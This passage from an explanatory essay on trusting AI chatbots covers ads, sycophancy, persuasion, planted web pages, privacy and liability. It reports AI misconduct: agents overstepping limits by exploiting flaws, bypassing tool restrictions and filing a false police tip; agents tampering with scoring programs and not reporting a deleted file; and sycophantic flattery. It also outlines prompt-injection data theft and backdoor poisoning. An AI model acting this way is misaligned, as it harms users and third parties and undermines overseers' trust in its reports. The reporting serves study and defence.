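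Someone with a motive to mislead may still be honest. Pharmacists earn money by selling medicines, and if that were reason enough to distrust them, hardly any adviser would deserve trust. Companies that run chatbots also have a motive to be accurate, since disappointed users can leave. But that mainly protects users against mistakes they would notice, and a slightly slanted recommendation is hard to spot.

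A small calculation can show how much distrust the motive justifies. A shopper with no prior opinion asks a chatbot which of two pairs of headphones is better. An unbiased chatbot would pick the better pair 80 per cent of the time. One manufacturer pays the chatbot's provider, and the shopper thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the payment makes the chatbot always pick that manufacturer's pair.

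The chatbot will pick the sponsored pair with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 if that pair is better, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 if it is worse. A recommendation of the sponsored pair is therefore right with probability 0.86/(0.86 + 0.44), or about 66 per cent. A recommendation of the other pair is still right 80 per cent of the time, because a biased chatbot would never make it.

So the motive justifies giving less weight to answers that favour the sponsor, even before anyone has found a bias. It doesn't justify discounting answers that go against the sponsor, or assuming that the sponsored product is worse. At 66 per cent, the sponsored headphones are still the better bet, but that is below the 80 per cent needed to act without checking in the low-stakes example.

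The 30 per cent is a guess, and evidence about what providers do should replace it. The shopper also has to know which manufacturer is the sponsor to tell which recommendations to discount.

### Advertising in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Lapis' *Does Claude Have Ads?* (2026) lists which other services had ads two days later. The position was roughly this:

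| Service | Advertising |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan |
| Google AI Mode | Labelled ads alongside answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers |
| Gemini app | None in October, but Google is preparing them |
| Claude | None |
| Perplexity | None, after an earlier attempt |

Companies' plans for ads in chatbots change quickly. In April, EMARKETER's *AI chatbots turn to ads as costs mount* reported that Google denied having plans for ads in Gemini. On 5 December, *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to put them inside Gemini conversations. Ads in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, reached ten more countries in October, and in the United States they can now appear after later questions in a conversation as well as the first (Sood, 2026, *Google AI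 Mode is getting more ads*). Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. It also has less to gain from them because it sells mainly to businesses, as Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* points out.

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads don't influence answers and that they are labeled and visually separate. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before, but says it doesn't show the chats to advertisers. During the test, it ruled out ads for users it believed to be under 18 and ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

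The rule about sensitive topics limits which conversations ads can appear beside, but not which products they can promote. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) cites WeightWatchers and a wellness brand as examples of successful advertisers. Both could presumably advertise beside a conversation about recipes without breaking the rule.

ChatGPT's ads and answers seem to be separated in the software as well as on the page. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply and another searches for suitable ads, using a language model to suggest candidates based on the conversation. If this is right, an advertiser can't buy a better mention in the answer.

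OpenAI could still gain indirectly from slanted answers, for example if its chatbot steered conversations towards things people might buy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) describes tools that help advertisers aim for sales and other results instead of clicks, so OpenAI can learn which conversations lead to purchases. This gives OpenAI a motive to slant answers, but there is no evidence that it does so.

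Critics expect advertising revenue to influence chatbots' answers eventually. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote as students that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" (quoted in Contrary Research's *Artificial Influence*, 2026). In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) compares OpenAI's modest start in advertising with those of Google and Facebook, and notes that OpenAI's announcement leaves room for new ad formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. OpenAI says in the same announcement that answers will always remain independent. An outside auditor could test that promise by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a company starts to advertise, and comparing how often it recommends that company's products.

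### Whether sponsorship changes recommendations

Experiments suggest that keeping sponsorship out of a chatbot's answers matters a great deal. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu and colleagues put language models in situations where the company running the chatbot would gain from one recommendation and the user from another. Most of the models favoured the company in several of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored options in 94 per cent. The results show that a company could get such behaviour from existing models, for instance through the system prompt, but not that any public chatbot behaves this way.

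Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether chatbots can steer buyers toward sponsored products. They randomly selected a fifth of the books on offer to be sponsored, then asked 2,012 people to choose a book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. People who used the search page chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time, barely more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, people chose a sponsored book 61.2 per cent of the time, and most didn't notice that it was steering them.

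Labelling the sponsored books didn't significantly reduce the effect, so shoppers may not act on a risk even when a label makes them aware of it. The sponsored books were selected at random, so many people who chose one had probably passed over another they would have liked at least as much. Choosing the wrong book is a small loss, but the same method could be used to sell pensions, where a wrong choice could cost the buyer much more.

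If these results hold for other products, a user has more reason to distrust a sponsored recommendation written into the answer than an ad in a box below it. Copilot's ads fall between these two types. According to Adblock Plus' *Ads in AI Report 2026* (2026), whose publisher makes an ad blocker, they appear below the answer but with an individual message above the sponsored content.

### Training on approval

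Seeking users' approval can also make answers less accurate, even when no advertiser is involved. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy, can come from the ratings used in post-training. Typically, people compare two replies and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, then adjust the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

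Suppose a user says something false, and raters compare a reply that corrects the error with one that agrees. If the raters choose the correction only when they notice the error, and they notice it 40 per cent of the time, the agreeing reply wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. Even this modest preference will make a chatbot agree nearly every time if it is trained hard enough on the raters' choices, because agreement has the higher average score.

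*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found in real rating data that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

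In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

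The trial could hardly have revealed the problem, since it measured whether people liked the answers, and the answers were too easy to like. OpenAI's statement in March 2026 that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust has a similar weakness. Those measures would be good evidence about the ads only if users would notice the ads' effects.

### The effects of flattering advice

In a 2026 *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots take the user's side in personal matters. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had agreed that the writer was at fault, the models still sided with the writer 51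 per cent of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some received flattering advice about a conflict, and others received advice that was less likely to take their side. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives. After a single conversation, those who received the flattering advice were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

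Users' ratings would therefore reward the harmful advice, and a company that wanted people to come back would have little commercial reason to stop it. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up with anyone. Strangers on Reddit may also be harsher than a friend would be, which weakens the comparison with the forum. This doesn't affect the experiments, which compared people who got flattering advice with people who didn't.

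Companies can reduce sycophancy when they measure it. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6 per cent of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o. The test doesn't measure how often the model flatters people in ordinary conversation. Even if a chatbot does well on such tests, users have reason to be wary when it says a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, because the chatbot has heard only one side.

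### Leading questions

Sycophancy also makes some ways of asking a question less useful than others. The cook could ask, "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" or "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin if I eat first, isn't it?" A sycophantic chatbot is more likely to agree with the second version whether or not the claim is true. Here are some invented figures for a claim that is equally likely to be true or false:

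| Way of asking | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if the claim is false | Chance that the claim is true, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Leading | 95% | 40% | 70% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two. The chatbot agrees with more true claims when the question is leading, but its agreement is weaker evidence that a claim is true, because it also accepts so many false ones. Disagreement becomes slightly more informative, since a claim the chatbot rejects despite a leading question has about a 92 per cent chance of being false, compared with 90 per cent after a neutral question.

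Models can go along with a false assumption even when they have the information to reject it. For *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen and colleagues asked five models to write misleading messages about medicines. One request stated that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, although these are two names for the same drug. The researchers had already checked that the models could match such names. OpenAI's GPT models complied every time. When the prompt said they could refuse and told them to recall the relevant facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94 per cent of the requests. These models are old, but it is still easy to try adding such instructions to a prompt.

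People can also check for sycophancy by asking about a quarrel or a plan as if it were someone else's, or by putting the opposite case in a new conversation. If a chatbot tells a tenant that the landlord is being unreasonable, then tells the same person posing as the landlord that the tenant is, its support is very little evidence for either side. If it gives the same verdict both times, sycophancy probably wasn't the cause, although the verdict could still be wrong for other reasons.

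### Political persuasion

A chatbot could also be set up to change its users' minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), also in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how well this works by having 76,977 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. They instructed the models to argue for a particular position and compared how strongly people agreed with it on a scale from 0 to 100. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

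Post-training a model for persuasion raised its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect, of less than one point. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Instructions to concentrate on information reduced the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent.

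The researchers also estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive choices would move opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which nearly 30 per cent, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. Someone who checked only two or three of the claims might easily find nothing wrong.

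These findings don't show that inaccuracy is what persuades people, since a model producing as many facts as possible may run out of accurate ones. Nor do they show that ordinary chatbots push political views, because the researchers had told these models to. People in a paid study may also listen more patiently than voters would, and a change on a rating scale doesn't necessarily mean they will vote differently.

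The results suggest that giving many specific facts, like writing in an expert's style, is weak evidence that a chatbot's answer is right. People therefore have reason to distrust a chatbot's political arguments if its provider, or whoever writes its instructions, cares about the outcome. They can reduce the risk of being misled by asking for the best case on each side and checking the claims that would change their mind.

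### How planted pages reach an answer

People outside the company can influence a chatbot's answers by publishing pages for it to find, without any access to the company's systems. A search tool may fetch a page during a conversation, which can happen soon after the page is published. A company may also collect the page as training text. It can then affect answers only after the next round of training, but may do so even when the chatbot doesn't search.

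Planted pages work best on subjects that few other pages cover. Suppose someone publishes ten false pages on a subject, and a search tool picks five relevant pages at random. If there are also 990 genuine pages, the tool has about a 5 per cent chance of picking any false ones, and less than 1 chance in 100,000 of picking mostly false ones. If there are only ten genuine pages, there is a 50 per cent chance that most of the five will be false. If there are none, all five will be false. Real search tools rank pages instead of drawing them at random, so a good ranking can keep false pages out and a skilled forger can push them up, but in both cases the forger has far less competition on an obscure subject.

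Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026) reports that a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other people that the journalist was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion. Presumably nobody had published anything to the contrary. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes an experiment by Fractl, a digital marketing agency, in which models recommended a nonexistent company in up to 100 per cent of test runs. Roughly half of the brands the models suggested also changed when the researchers repeated a question. Asking for a recommendation twice can therefore show a user which suggestions are unstable, but it wouldn't expose an invented company that appears every time.

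The number of pages needed to affect training may also be small. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The larger models needed no more planted documents than the smaller ones, even though they had trained on far more text. Making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it spread a believable lie, so the study doesn't establish how many pages that would take.

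### Propaganda and false news

Governments have a reason to try to influence chatbots' answers. Russian propaganda networks systematically target AI models, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, as reported by The Decoder. In NewsGuard's August 2025 test, the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims in the news ranged from 10 per cent for Claude to 57 per cent for Inflection's chatbot, with Gemini at 17 per cent and ChatGPT at 40 per cent. Perplexity had rejected every false claim a year earlier, but repeated them in 47 per cent of cases in 2025.

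In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time in January. That rate is probably higher than neutral questions would produce, because some of NewsGuard's prompts were leading and some asked for help in spreading a false claim. Being able to search doesn't necessarily make chatbots more reliable on breaking news, since false pages often appear before anyone has corrected them.

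A later test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), was more favourable. Journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. They put the questions to popular chatbots and the largest search engines, and concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well. This is evidence against assuming that a state can get any chatbot to repeat false stories by publishing enough pages of them. It doesn't prove that chatbots have improved, because the questions differed from those in NewsGuard's regular audits.

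The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published a less reassuring analysis in August. It had asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and recorded 39 major errors over five months. Some errors came before Full Fact had published a fact check on the subject, when there may have been little reliable material to find, and others came afterwards. In some cases, though, chatbots later answered correctly and cited Full Fact's work. This suggests a reason to distrust answers about a story that broke today, and to ask again once independent reporters have looked into it. The count of 39 is not an error rate, and it doesn't measure how well chatbots handle older and better-documented events.

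### Fake shops

Criminals plant pages to make money directly. In June 2026, Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found that ChatGPT had linked to cloned websites of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The fake shops offered discounts of up to 80 per cent and stole shoppers' payment details, according to Shah (2026), in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* adds that the scammers had taken advantage of Russell & Bromley's disappearance as an independent retailer. Shoppers were still looking for its website, which no longer worked as it used to. Ask Silver suspected that somebody had planted the pages for AI models to find, but the links alone don't prove it.

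In November, The Verge reported a larger test by the company Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15 per cent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 per cent and Gemini in 4 per cent. The risky sites included ones that impersonated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Landymore reports that 57 per cent of the answers that showed a risky site recommended it, 34 per cent listed it without comment and only 9 per cent warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24 per cent of its answers that showed a risky site.

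Podqi sells brand protection, which includes finding and removing fakes, so it gains if brands worry about this. As with the headphones, its interest is a reason to check how it decided which sites were risky, not to assume that it exaggerated. Ask Silver, which found the cloned shops, has a similar interest. The percentages also depend on the choice of questions. Small brands and requests for regional websites produced more risky results, so someone looking for Birkenstock's main website probably faces a lower risk than average.

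Even Gemini's rate of 1 answer in 25 is too high for a shopper to enter card details without checking the link. Looking at the site isn't much of a check, because a cloned shop is made to look like the original. A shopper can compare the web address with one printed on a receipt or the product's packaging. If the brand is so small that the shopper can't find its address in any independent source, the chatbot probably had little reliable information to find either.

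## Entrusting a chatbot with secrets or with actions

Users can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, by looking it up or asking a pharmacist, or they can ignore it. But they can't take back a secret once they've sent it, just as a shopper who types card details into a cloned shop can't get them back by discovering the fraud a minute later. Some of a chatbot's actions can't be undone either. For example, a chatbot with access to an email account can send a message before the account's owner has read it.

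A chatbot's accuracy does little to protect a user who entrusts it with secrets or actions. It could answer every question about a divorce correctly while its provider stored the conversation where the other side's lawyers might obtain it. A user can therefore believe a chatbot's answers and still reasonably refuse to tell it anything private.

### Where a conversation goes

A message to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini goes to the provider's servers, because the model runs there and not on the user's phone. The provider stores the conversation, and staff or contractors may read some conversations to investigate abuse or rate the answers. It may also train later models on them. Providers change their terms often, but at the end of 2025 the standard terms for individual users were roughly these:

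| Service | Training on chats | How long the provider keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude | The user chooses, but the switch starts in the "on" position | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Gemini | Yes, unless the user turns off saved activity | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

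All three make exceptions, for instance where the law requires a longer period. Deleting a Gemini chat didn't remove copies that reviewers had already seen, and Google told users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Switching off training doesn't undo past training, because nobody can easily remove a single conversation from a trained model. Business versions of these services generally exclude chats from training by default, so an employee who pastes a client's contract into a personal account may give it less protection than the employer has paid for.

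Someone who runs an open model on their own computer avoids all this, though such a model is usually weaker. A user can also leave out any details the question doesn't need. The cook can ask about ibuprofen and warfarin without giving a name or a date of birth.

### When a court wants the chats

A court can order a provider to hand over chats even if the provider follows its own terms. In May 2025, in a copyright case that the *New York Times* and others had brought against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. For more than four months, OpenAI kept many ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, despite its promise to delete them. In November the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The people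 who wrote those chats had no part in the dispute. Removing names protects them less when a chat describes the writer's illness, job and home town.

Investigators can also find chats on a user's own devices. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to work out possible defences and then shared the results with his lawyers. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the documents. Attorney–client privilege did not cover them, because Claude is not a lawyer and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats to others, including the authorities. The protection for work prepared for litigation did not apply because Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked for the documents.

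A magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had used ChatGPT to prepare the case, and the judge refused the other side's request to see the material. Litigants lose the protection for litigation work by showing it to an opponent, and the judge reasoned that using ChatGPT disclosed nothing to anyone because it is a tool, not a person.

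The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because Warner was doing a lawyer's work, while Heppner had lawyers who were not involved. Rakoff's argument from the privacy policy is the most open to dispute, since email providers also reserve the right to pass messages to the authorities, and people don't lose privilege by emailing their lawyers. But even without that argument, the privilege may fail because Claude is not a lawyer. Neither ruling binds other courts, so anyone with information that only their lawyer should hear has good reason to tell the lawyer before telling a chatbot.

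### The sale of Character.AI

The company that controls a user's stored conversations can change too. Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, often for weeks or months, stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. Its maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days later a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale of the company or its data would have to address children's safety and privacy. The group said the service had more than 20 million monthly users.

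That notice only reserved the right to object. In November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of the data on the proposed terms (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They said the company had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The auction was set for 1 December. In late November, the chats on offer included those of 2.1 million minors, and the only bidder the company had disclosed had been formed a day before its selection. Officials said that some conversations with children were explicit (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*).

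A sale of this kind gives users' chats to an owner they never chose. The buyer might protect those chats well, but users could not have judged that when they wrote to a character a year earlier.

It can be reasonable to distrust a provider's promises about secrets even if the provider is honest now, because its archive of chats may outlast the company or its current owners. Deleting chats early removes most of this reason for distrust, since a company that deletes them after 30 days has only the last 30 days of chats to sell.

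### Secrets that leak through a web page

Outsiders may try to steal secrets that users have shared with a chatbot. Willison (2026) describes how this could work with Claude, which can remember past conversations and open web pages. In an attack known as prompt injection, the attacker writes a page containing instructions for the model, which may follow them as if they came from the user. The instructions might be to add the user's recent answers to the end of a web address and open that address. The attacker's server records every address requested, so the attacker can then read the answers.

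Anthropic had guarded against this by letting Claude open only the exact addresses that a user had typed or a search had returned, but Ayush Paul found a flaw in the design. OECD's *Claude AI Vulnerabilities Enable Silent Data Theft and Malicious Redirects* (2026) records an earlier set of flaws, and Anthropic patched the main one. These discoveries are not evidence that thieves used the flaws. The attack needs private data, outside text and a way to send something out, so a user with a sensitive question can reduce the risk by turning off the chatbot's memory or its web access.

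### Permissions, reversibility and confirmation

An agent is a chatbot that uses software tools to carry out tasks. The damage it can do depends first on what its owner lets it access. Let q be the chance that it does something unwanted during a task, and L the largest loss its permissions allow. If a confirmation step stops a share d of unwanted actions, and the owner can undo a share r of the loss afterwards, the average loss per task is at most q(1 − d)(1 − r)L.

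Suppose an agent buys household goods and makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of tasks, with no confirmation step and no refunds:

| Arrangement | Average loss per task, at most | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an account holding $5,000 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Same account, agent that errs a tenth as often | $5 | $5,000 |
| Original agent with a $100 prepaid card | $1 | $100 |
| Same card, with 80 per cent of any loss refundable | $0.20 | $20 |

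Here, a prepaid card reduces the risk more than a much better agent would, and only the card reduces the worst-case loss. Since most users can't measure the chance of failure, q, but can choose the possible loss, L, they will usually do better to start by limiting the agent's permissions.

A limit on an agent has to be part of the system it uses, because an instruction is only more text for the model to process. In August 2026 an Australian developer, Andrew Bird, drew attention with an account of an assistant that exploited weaknesses in a gym's booking system when asked to book a class. The security company Aikido then built an imitation booking system with two such weaknesses and had an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 use it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the assistant exploited a flaw in nine of ten tests, and recommends controls in the booking software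 and the accounts as well as in the agent's instructions. If the software rejects unauthorised requests, the gym doesn't have to rely on every agent not to make them.

Confirmation steps help only if people understand what they are approving. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent that started with a request to summarise a web page. The agent tried one tool to fetch the page and then another, followed a redirect, unpacked an archive and wrote a decoder. Since mid-August its default setting has let it run such steps without asking. But a user asked about each step might have approved them all, because each was defensible on its own. Confirmation is most useful just before an agent pays, sends, publishes or deletes something, and people are more likely to read requests when they get few of them.

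*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model sorted them and rated 79 per cent as causing no real damage or a minor, recoverable loss, and 3.4 per cent as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people seldom post about tasks that went well, so the figures can't show how often agents misbehave. They do suggest that many users already avoid worse harm because agents' mistakes can be undone.

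### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies.

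During an automated test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The test had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms in general. Limiting the model to a short list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and clicking links, would have prevented the tip even if nobody had foreseen it.

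The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of the outcome, but this tip failed to reach investigators because it was marked as spam, not because any Anthropic safeguard stopped it.

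Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It said it was changing its training. It also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm its monitoring reliably catches such actions. This happened in tests and internal use, so it doesn't show how often customers' agents do the same.

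The company considered these cases much less serious than earlier ones in which Claude broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one of those, a model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). Anthropic had records of everything its models did, but such records can limit the damage only if somebody examines them in time. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company found those in August, and they showed a break-in from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

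The record should also come from the system rather than the agent, because models sometimes misreport their work. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agent both went too far and used some form of deception.

### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

Agents differ enormously in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test gives 20 models 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. In one example from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent asked to free space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was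 using, then finished without reporting it. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

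The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Over 20 tasks like these, someone using GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 15 per cent chance of at least one case of cheating, while someone using Gemini 3.8 Flash should expect 12 or 13 cases. Any general opinion of chatbots would be badly wrong about one of the two. Knowing which company made the model isn't enough either, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. This kind of distrust should apply to particular models, and people who don't know which model runs their agent have reason to limit its permissions.

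The rates are imprecise. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences between the top models mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom models is too large for this uncertainty to explain. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, which is a reason to examine its method. The ranking also depends on the danger being tested, so a user might choose one model to read unfamiliar websites and another to work on shared files. Google's newest models, for example, were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions in web pages and files.

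Britain's AI Security Institute found a much narrower spread when it gave cybersecurity tasks to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*), at rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Those models are older and the tasks were different, so the results don't contradict Gray Swan's. They give some support to a general precaution, since every model tested cheated.

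Even one model's rate can change with its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports on six leading models run as 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 per cent did so when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Labelling a cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Gray Swan's figure for a model is therefore weak evidence about how a team of agents will behave, particularly one that mixes models from both ends of the table.

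### Who answers for the harm

A chatbot can't compensate anyone for a loss that can't be undone, so it matters which person or company has to. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website said that it gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.

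The makers of models have been harder to hold responsible. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Moffatt had believed the airline's chatbot and lost money, so the two decisions are compatible. Neither settles who is liable when somebody's own agent deletes their files. Providers' terms often limit what they will pay. OpenAI's terms for individuals, for example, have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees, although consumer law may override such limits.

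A user can therefore have good reason to entrust a task to an agent when the business offering it is clearly responsible for the result. Suppose the cook's pharmacy provides a chatbot that can only reorder one repeat prescription for warfarin. The cook can cancel an order before collecting it, the pharmacy's own system logs each request, and a pharmacist checks the tablets and is responsible for handing them over. The cook could reasonably use this chatbot even if the model were only moderately reliable. If the chatbot could also change the dose without a pharmacist's approval, the pharmacy would still keep the log and be liable, but the cook might have taken the wrong dose for a week before anyone read the log.

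## When distrust is a mistake

Distrusting a chatbot can leave people worse off. A patient who refuses to use a pharmacy's reordering chatbot because it runs on AI is no safer, since a pharmacist checks the tablets either way, and might run out of warfarin if nobody answers the phone. People may distrust chatbots mistakenly because they rely on evidence about models that have since been replaced, judge every use by one failure, forget how often the alternative is wrong, or react to the word "AI" without looking at results.

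Medical ethicists have described cases of this kind. A patient who rejects a well-tested program out of prejudice against the chief executive of the company behind it has no good reason to do so. A doctor who sees an approved program recommend something dangerous is right to reject that recommendation, but wrong to ignore all its later suggestions. By contrast, a patient from an ethnic minority has good reason to distrust a diagnostic program trained only on data from other groups.

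### Twenty overrides, eight of them right

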